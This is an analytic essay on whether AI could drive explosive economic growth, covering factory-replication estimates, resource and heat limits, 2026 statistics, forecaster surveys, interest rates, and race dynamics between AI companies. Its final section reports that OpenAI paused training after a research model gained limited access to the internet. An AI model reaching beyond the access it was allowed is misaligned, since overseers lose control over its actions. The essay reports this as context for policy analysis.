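Construction delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. If growth is 80% a year, capital that sits idle for two years could have grown fivefold elsewhere. On average, materials sit idle for about half the construction time, because builders install some of them near the end. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Raising the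 average wait for buildings to two years would cut growth at emergency use from 79% to about 48%. Slow construction could therefore delay doublings by months, but growth would still be far above today's rate.

Consumption has the largest effect. Binder uses a standard rule for how much a society would choose to save:

growth = (Von Neumann rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less people value the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer. The last row of the table matches a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5. With plants used as they are today, a continuous growth rate of 23% amounts to 26% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Even if machines can do every job, then, whether physical output grows explosively depends on how intensively plants are used and how much people save.

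Other rich countries give broadly similar results. In a simpler set of tables with 45 industries, assuming free labour and plants used as much as they are today, the average is 54%. The United States is also at 54%, Germany at 39%, Japan at 50% and France at 68%. Some of the spread probably comes from how each country values its capital, since France's factories are unlikely to be able to multiply so much faster than Germany's. Binder left Britain and Ireland out of the average because their data were clearly unreliable.

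### Oil, electricity and metals

Oil would run short first. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could still extract about 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that building a second economy of today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Building an economy five times today's size would take more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times today's size, and coal much longer, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

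An economy without fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital. At the prices expected for 2030, Binder finds growth of 45% a year with solar power and four hours of battery storage, and 50% with nuclear power. His main results account for the change of fuel by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth only to 70%. The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is therefore too short for an economy without fossil fuels. If we apply his rule for consumption to the 45% figure, growth falls to 23% and doubling takes three years. That estimate leaves out construction lags and assumes only four hours of storage, which would not last the night.

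Metals are less of a problem, mainly because the fastest-growing economy relies most on steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Copper is scarcer. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms lie scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before that point, aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would need to be thicker.

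The worst shortages affect metals that industry uses in small amounts. Mining a tonne of dysprosium, which is used in magnets for motors that run hot, would take seven times as much capital in an economy ten times larger. Overall, Binder estimates that poorer ores would cut growth by about two percentage points over the first several doublings.

### The first doubling takes longest

To grow as fast as possible, today's economy would need a different mix of industries, with construction rising from 5% to 20% of output and machinery from 1% to 17%. Binder modelled this change using 71 broad industries, assuming that AI could already do every job. He held consumption at today's level and looked for the quickest route to fast growth. He treated energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size because nearly every industry uses energy. The table shows how many years energy production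 takes to multiply.

| Assumptions | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants used as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Emergency use, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Power stations take longer to double because they need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy. Robot numbers reach about 20 million in the fourth year. At first, factories might even hire more people, and physical goods would become more expensive because investors would outbid consumers for machines and builders.

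A simpler calculation shows why the timing depends so little on the size of the initial investment. If investors put 13% of GDP each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests all its output, that sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the sector soon finances most of its own growth.

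These doubling times assume that one planner directs every industry without mistakes and that automated methods work well from the first day. Real firms would have to discover which machines were worth building, and many would guess wrong. But partial automation would give them a head start, because investors would have shifted money towards machinery before AI could do everything. Five years or so is a reasonable estimate of how quickly factories could physically complete a first doubling, counted from when machines can do all the physical work.

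### Cheaper factories and older methods

The calculation so far assumes 2017 production methods, but an automated economy would not need offices, canteens, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. Removing these raises growth at emergency use from 68% to 88% a year, assuming a realistic construction lag for each industry, shortened by AI as far as current examples allow.

Firms would also prefer cheaper equipment, even if it wore out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good purchase when the economy doubles every 20 or 30 years. If the economy doubled every year, the machine's output in its last 20 years would be negligible compared with total output, so a cheaper machine that lasted ten years would be better.

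Some old methods would become attractive again once robots made labour cheap. An American steelworks in 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel. Industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, and the Von Neumann rate of the American economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947.

Combining such changes, Binder arrives at a central estimate of 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The case for removing offices is strong, but the other gains are much less certain. For example, he had Claude estimate how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, and no measurements support those figures. His central estimate also leaves out the effects of scarcer resources, which could be severe for an economy without fossil fuels.

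### Could the real economy follow the tables?

The most advanced chip factories may be much harder to copy than steelworks, because they depend on a few very complicated machines. Binder argues that chips are a small part of the capital, so industry could compensate for slow construction by building extra capacity early, but he admits he has not studied the problem in detail. The question cannot be settled from the input-output tables either, because they group simple and advanced chips in the same industry.

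The need for chips depends mostly on Carlsmith's estimate. If one server replaces 130 people, replacing all 160 million or so American workers would take about 1.2 million servers with 10 million AI chips. Chip production would then be unlikely to limit the first few doublings. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. At the high end, the same workforce would need a billion chips, and chip production could easily limit how fast everything else grows.

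Binder points out that using tables from 2017 makes the estimate cautious in one respect, because firms would find methods that suit robots better. But the official figures value capital after depreciation, which makes the estimated growth too fast. A lorry halfway through its life might be recorded at half its original price, even though it carries as much as a new one, and a growing economy has to buy new lorries at full price. If the accounts value capital at two-thirds of its cost when new, factories need 1.5 times as much investment as the calculation assumes. Growth would then be roughly a third lower, and a doubling time of 1.2 years would become nearly two. This could cancel much of the gain from better methods.

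Permits and the time firms take to adopt new technology are further obstacles. Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion, and that AI workers would spread faster than cars or trains did because they would be more like newly arrived skilled workers than a new kind of machine. This is plausible for software, but a factory still needs land, a power connection and permission to build. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital, so firms could apply well in advance. But if permits took three years and industry doubled every year, firms would have to apply now for eight times as many factories as they were building. Few planning offices could process that many applications without automation.

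An economy that doubles every year also needs enough demand for its output. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that companies and countries would keep investing to compete. Tenfold growth takes just over three doublings, so ordinary consumption could absorb the output for perhaps five to ten years, including the slow first doubling. After that, growth at the same pace would need new kinds of goods, an arms race or owners who valued expansion for its own sake. Investors who expected demand to run out would stop building factories before it did.

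All the calculations assume robots that can do any physical job, which nobody has built. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that control has been the main problem, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under intelligent control, but they don't show that a $30,000 robot could work almost non-stop for years at human speed. The Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid for about $13,500, but it is the size of a child.

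The price of robots matters less than whether they can do every job. Suppose people still had to do one task in 20. Binder argues that workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, and that AI would probably have learned the last task by then. Letting workers move has the same effect in the ten-task economy, and the arithmetic is correct if people can switch jobs freely.

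The difficulty would come sooner in the industries that have to grow most. Machinery's share of output, for example, would rise about 16-fold. If people still did one task in 20 there, the industry would need about four-fifths of its present workforce at today's level of total output, and 1.6 times its present workforce after one doubling. Most of these people would be doing a job that is unusually hard to automate, and former office workers might need years of training to do it. The reply therefore implies that one missing task in 20 would be manageable for the first few doublings, but twentyfold growth takes just over four, and the last task might still not be automatable by then.

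*The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that full automation may never happen, but argues that this is a question of technology, not economics. That is only partly true, because saving, demand and permits also affect the result. In introducing a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. That is fair, but they still show that a shortage of factories is a poor reason to expect slow growth if machines can do all the work.

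### Energy, heat and the size of the Earth

Binder examined how far better energy technology could raise the maximum growth rate. A power source that takes a year to produce the energy needed to build it cannot grow by more than 100% a year, even if nothing else limits it. For an economy that runs on today's solar panels, he estimates that this takes about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 64% a year. A steel plant produces the steel needed to build it in less than a month, so energy is the tightest constraint.

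He then designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. The panels are thin plastic sheets that workers or robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and transmission lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The system takes about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to build it. When the factories that make it and the time each step takes are included, the system could double about every 16 days.

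This is an upper limit set by energy alone, and the whole economy would probably grow more slowly. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, which Binder finds harder to analyse from basic physics. The design also uses a catalyst that would have to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

Faster growth would reach the planet's limits sooner. People use energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times as much, or just over eight doublings. Some materials would run short much earlier. The panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts, and copper later.

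Heat sets another limit, since almost all the energy people use ends up warming the Earth. At 18 terawatts the effect is tiny, about 0.035 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 3.5 watts, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The 1,000-fold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu mention would raise the average temperature by about 9°C, before counting the further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels on pale desert would still add some.

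Explosive physical growth would therefore be brief unless industry moved into space or used much less energy per unit of output. If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, it would grow a hundredfold in about eight years and pass the limit of the land in ten. If it doubled every three years, it would reach those points in 20 and 25 years.

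## What current statistics, forecasters and markets show

A few AI-related series already double at least as fast as the automated economy that Binder describes, but the economy as a whole grows far more slowly. US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace at which it would take about 21 years to double (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The fast series could be the beginning of explosive growth or just a boom in one industry. While that industry is small, total output would look much the same in either case.

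### Series that double within months

OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It had passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Both increases imply a doubling every seven or eight months. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

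The two companies together therefore earn a little over $100 billion a year. Suppose this doubles every eight months, while world output, now about $120 trillion, grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| AI revenue compared with world output | Date |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Summer 2026 |
| 1% | Early 2029 |
| 10% | Mid-2031 |
| 100% | Late 2033 |

Revenue can't keep growing at this rate into the mid-2030s unless the rest of the economy speeds up too. The calculation doesn't show when revenue growth will slow, and if revenue doubled once a year instead, it would still reach the level of world output in 2037. Revenue could technically exceed world output, because when a software firm pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays for a data centre, both payments count as revenue, but output counts only the value each company adds.

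The calculation also can't show that AI makes the economy larger. A firm that cuts a $100,000 salary and spends the money on AI raises AI revenue without producing anything more. Even if all AI revenue were extra output, its growth would now add only about 0.15 percentage points a year to world growth. AI revenue would have to reach about a sixth of world output before its growth alone could add 30 percentage points a year, which on this path would happen around the end of 2031.

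Data-centre investment is larger but grows more slowly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, investment doubles in about 15 months. In the US national accounts, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). That pace would double it in a little over two years.

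A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not its AI ever proves useful. Investment is therefore a better guide to what companies expect AI to earn than to what it produces. Much of the spending also goes on imports, which GDP excludes. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imports of computer chips and similar goods held back American growth. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported chips, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $40.

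AI investment may replace other investment too. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey attributes this to competition from data centres, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since heavy borrowing for data centres would tend to push up interest rates.

Computing power grows faster than spending because chips keep getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If hardware prices also halve every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, computing power doubles about every seven months. But about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't outpace income for long. With constant spending, computing power would double only every 2.5 years. Its effect on output also depends on how well computing can replace other inputs to production.

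METR measures what an AI system can do by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system succeeds at 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

METR then corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which systems succeed 80% of the time.

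The time horizon has reached the limit of METR's test. Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can tell from this series whether the doubling has continued.

Doubling the time horizon also does not double the work that AI can do. Most of the tasks used to measure it involve software and have results that are easy to check. If a system completes 16-hour tasks half the time, someone still has to find out which attempts succeeded. A rise from 16 to 32 hours also makes no difference to a job made up of ten-minute manual tasks.

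### Output, productivity and jobs

Quarterly GDP growth is too erratic to show a change of trend quickly. It rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then was down to 0.2% by the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*). Early estimates are also uncertain. In November the government raised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, an unusually large revision (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*). Even if growth stayed at 4.3%, output would take more than 16 years to double.

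Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should respond more directly to automation. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but by a more typical 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is still slightly below the 2.43% a year of 1996–2001, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT was released.

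Manufacturing has done worse, with productivity rising at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter and output at 1.3%. Factories would have to speed up first in an industrial explosion, so on this evidence one has not started.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity, and over the past year real hourly pay rose by 1.0%, about half as fast as output per hour. We would expect labour's share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but it could also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies, and the decline began long before today's AI.

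There is little sign of job losses across the economy. Hours worked rose slightly in the third quarter, and layoffs in September were little changed at 1.6 million. The clearest evidence of an effect concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19%.

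*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies that make the cause less certain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but these weren't strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Firms may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as weak demand.

AI adoption is growing quickly, but more slowly than AI revenue. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would double in a little over two years, but it can double only about twice before every firm uses AI. Wider use takes time to affect profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding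 their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits has stayed at 37%. Electricity and steam also spread for decades before productivity rose much, so AI could still have a large effect later.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Capital's share of income and the makeup of the capital stock might show an acceleration in growth earlier than GDP does. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) uses them to look for a coming "singularity", defined as growth above 20% a year. In its model, the supply of labour is fixed and capital keeps improving. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, capital earns a growing share of income and growth accelerates.

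In one of his simulations, where capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast. It passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, so the share rises for decades before growth looks unusual.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning and applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month and adds others. The table combines its results for July 2026 with the newer figures for productivity and labour's share.

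| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers easily (elasticity above one) | Unclear, with estimates near one | No estimate that is updated regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Faster since 2019, but within its past range |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the threshold | Still rising |
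| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped by Stanford as ambiguous |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Still rising; computing equipment has recovered |
| Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | No | No estimate that is updated regularly |

The newer data change these results only slightly. Computing equipment's share of the capital stock was falling when Nordhaus wrote, and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. Labour's share is at a record low, but this is close to what he projected. If labour receives 53%, capital and everything else receive 47%. Nordhaus extrapolated a rise of about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take the non-labour share to 80% in about 70 years, in the mid-2090s. He projected 2100, give or take 20 years.

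Extrapolations like this are a weak guide because they assume AI will affect the economy as gradually as computers did. The tests are more useful for detecting a change in pace, and so far there has been none in capital's share.

Stanford dropped the capital-to-output ratio because it could rise or fall. Some kinds of capital might multiply before automation had raised output much, raising the ratio. Later, once growth came from accumulating capital, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more output, so the ratio would fall.

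The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades 12 indicators by comparing recent values with a range simulated from data up to 2019. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, including growth in output, productivity and energy use. Real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of computing equipment and software gave mild evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock gave strong evidence. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

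Six of the 12 indicators exceed the 80% line, more than the two or three or so that would be expected by chance if the indicators were unrelated. But several of these indicators measure nearly the same thing. The method also assumes that past trends stopped in 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old rate can still be graded "strong". Both strong indicators are continuing old trends, so they are poor evidence that recent AI has changed anything.

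One of the new indicators directly tests how far machines are building other machines. It measures the share of spending on a product that ultimately pays for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that the industry could reproduce itself without people. The share for electronics manufacturing is flat or slightly falling. This indicator is close to the measurement proposed in *Explosive growth from substitution*, but it covers electronics in general, and AI supply chains could be changing faster.

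### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists about AI, which the survey Davidson consulted had not done. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Most participants spent hours on the survey, and the experts received $100 an hour.

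They considered three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

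AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecasts for yearly US growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
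| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups agree closely about the near future, and even the AI experts' highest median is far below 30%. Rapid AI would still matter a great deal, because an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the United States has not had a decade of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001.

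Economists most often said they expected so little extra growth because firms take decades to make full use of a new technology. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it. That record is weak evidence about the rapid scenario, because no economy has ever had machines like the ones it describes.

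The forecast of 3.5% is surprisingly low. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, it corresponds to machines taking over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with about 1.7% since 1950. So by the late 2040s, nearly 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks, firms would be automating only a little faster than they did with tractors and computers. That would require very slow adoption or strong preferences for human work. The economists may also have been reluctant to forecast a number far outside historical experience.

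The uncertainty around their medians is wide. For growth in 2045–49 with rapid AI, the typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7%, and the typical AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. Some experts forecast growth much higher than 10%, but Karger and colleagues treated those forecasts as 10% when they combined the full distributions.

Forecasters disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This is evidence against 80,000 Hours' claim that objections to explosive growth are mostly doubts about whether the machines are possible. It also means that better AI alone may not lead forecasters to agree, because many who accept the first step in the argument reject the third.

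The researchers contacted 4,866 experts but used answers from only 121. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known economists, and the rest were younger and more likely to be European than the economists invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for a special interest in AI, which may have made some people more likely to take part.

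### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be better informed than survey answers. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that expecting explosive growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Lenders can then demand a higher return. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

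The usual formula is Binder's rule for saving, rearranged:

real interest rate = discount rate + η × growth in consumption per person

If the discount rate is 1%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 30% for the next five, average growth over the decade would be 16%, and the ten-year real interest rate should rise to 17%. No such rise has occurred, so investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth within a few years.

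They might still think it possible. The next table shows the ten-year rate if investors give the jump various probabilities.

| Probability of the jump in growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

A 10% chance that everyone will be several times richer within ten years raises the ten-year interest rate by less than a percentage point. A bond would be worth little to its owner in that world, so the 10% chance cuts its price by about 7.5%, but this loss is spread over ten years. Many other things can move interest rates by that much. A ten-year rate also doesn't reflect what investors expect after the mid-2030s.

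The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts current real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation, but 2026 is a poor year for this test because other factors could also have raised rates. War with Iran pushed up energy prices, inflation reached 3.6% in September, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). Borrowing to build data centres may also have raised rates, even if lenders expect only ordinary growth.

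In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, including on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

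One possible explanation is that the new models impressed investors less than they had expected. But those two years had only a few major releases, and other economic news in the weeks after each one could also have moved yields. The result is some evidence that investors' belief in explosive growth was not increasing at that time, but much weaker evidence about what they think of the systems released since.

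Yields could also fall if investors expected explosive growth but did not expect to benefit from it. The formula assumes that everyone's consumption grows with the economy, but someone who expects AI to take their job and enrich others has good reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Betting on explosive growth is also unattractive because the bet pays most when the winner is already rich, and in the worst case no one survives to receive the money.

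The same fear could raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy them partly as insurance against losing their income to AI. The model assumes that a sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's consumption by 25%. A 1% yearly chance of such an event roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares. High prices would then reflect demand for protection against a small risk rather than expectations of rapid growth. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen warns that one of its other results is wrong as stated. The insurance motive comes from earlier research on how innovation displaces existing workers and firms.

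Actual investment gives a similar picture to interest rates. In the GATE model, optimal AI investment for 2025 is about a quarter of world output, or 15% if investors are unsure how far automation can go and developers capture only part of the value of their research. The four largest technology companies plan to invest about 0.6% of world output in 2026. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, or may be sticking with familiar expectations. They also accept that investors may have noticed something important that the model leaves out.

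## Why a fast transition might be impossible to stop, undo or redirect

If measured growth did start accelerating towards 30% a year, a government that disliked the results might try to stop the transition, give people their old work back or change who benefits. People who call a fast transition irreversible expect all three attempts to fail, each for different reasons.

### Why rivals keep going

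A firm can undercut its competitors by automating faster than they do, and a country can build more weapons the same way. A firm or country that holds back alone falls behind, and its rivals go on creating the dangers it hoped to avoid. Each therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

The table shows this for two rivals that each choose whether to pause. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the side making the choice.

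| Choice | Other side pauses | Other side continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Continuing gives the higher number in both columns, so both sides continue and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

But suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of AI systems it had no time to test. Each side would then prefer to pause if it were sure the other was pausing too. Good inspections might be enough to end the race without penalties.

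The argument therefore depends on what leaders think winning is worth. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump has said whoever wins with AI wins. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI mainly as a contest with China. If both governments think this way, they are in the situation the table describes, and inspections alone would not hold them back.

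The argument is also wrong to assume that restraint must cover everyone. It would only have to cover those able to catch up, and for now they are few, because training the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Countries that control the supply of chips can slow others down without their consent. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a simultaneous, verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. But a leader that is six months ahead can stop for up to six months before a rival overtakes it, though only once, because stopping uses up its lead.

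Even a successful agreement would come under growing pressure if wages kept rising relative to the cost of robots, as they do in Trammell and Korinek's model. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 a year and does the work of someone who costs $50,000. An employer who breaks a ban on robots saves $10,000 a year. If pay rises by 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, after 35 years the worker costs $100,000 and the saving is $60,000, six times what it was.

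Trammell and Korinek conclude that it will be difficult to steer technology permanently so that growth continues and workers keep a substantial share of income. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last for centuries, but a much weaker reason to doubt that governments could maintain one for ten or twenty years. The saving in this example would grow to about $21,000 after ten years and $34,000 after twenty.

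### Pauses and calls for pacing in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their most important work three times in 2026:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of learning from data | At least six weeks |

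OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research systems and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

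These pauses show that competition does not force a leading company to keep going without a break. But OpenAI had an urgent problem to fix. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The delay is only partial, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

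The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But losing six weeks would offset little of the recent acceleration. If Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks every year, the 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimates would fall only to about 1.7-fold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

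In November Amodei added that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, which he considers optimistic, so the waiting periods would total at most 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

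OpenAI and Anthropic both want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out. But competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The same article cites Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down would benefit the companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, the companies have commercial reasons to slow down as well as to race, but they lack permission to slow down together.

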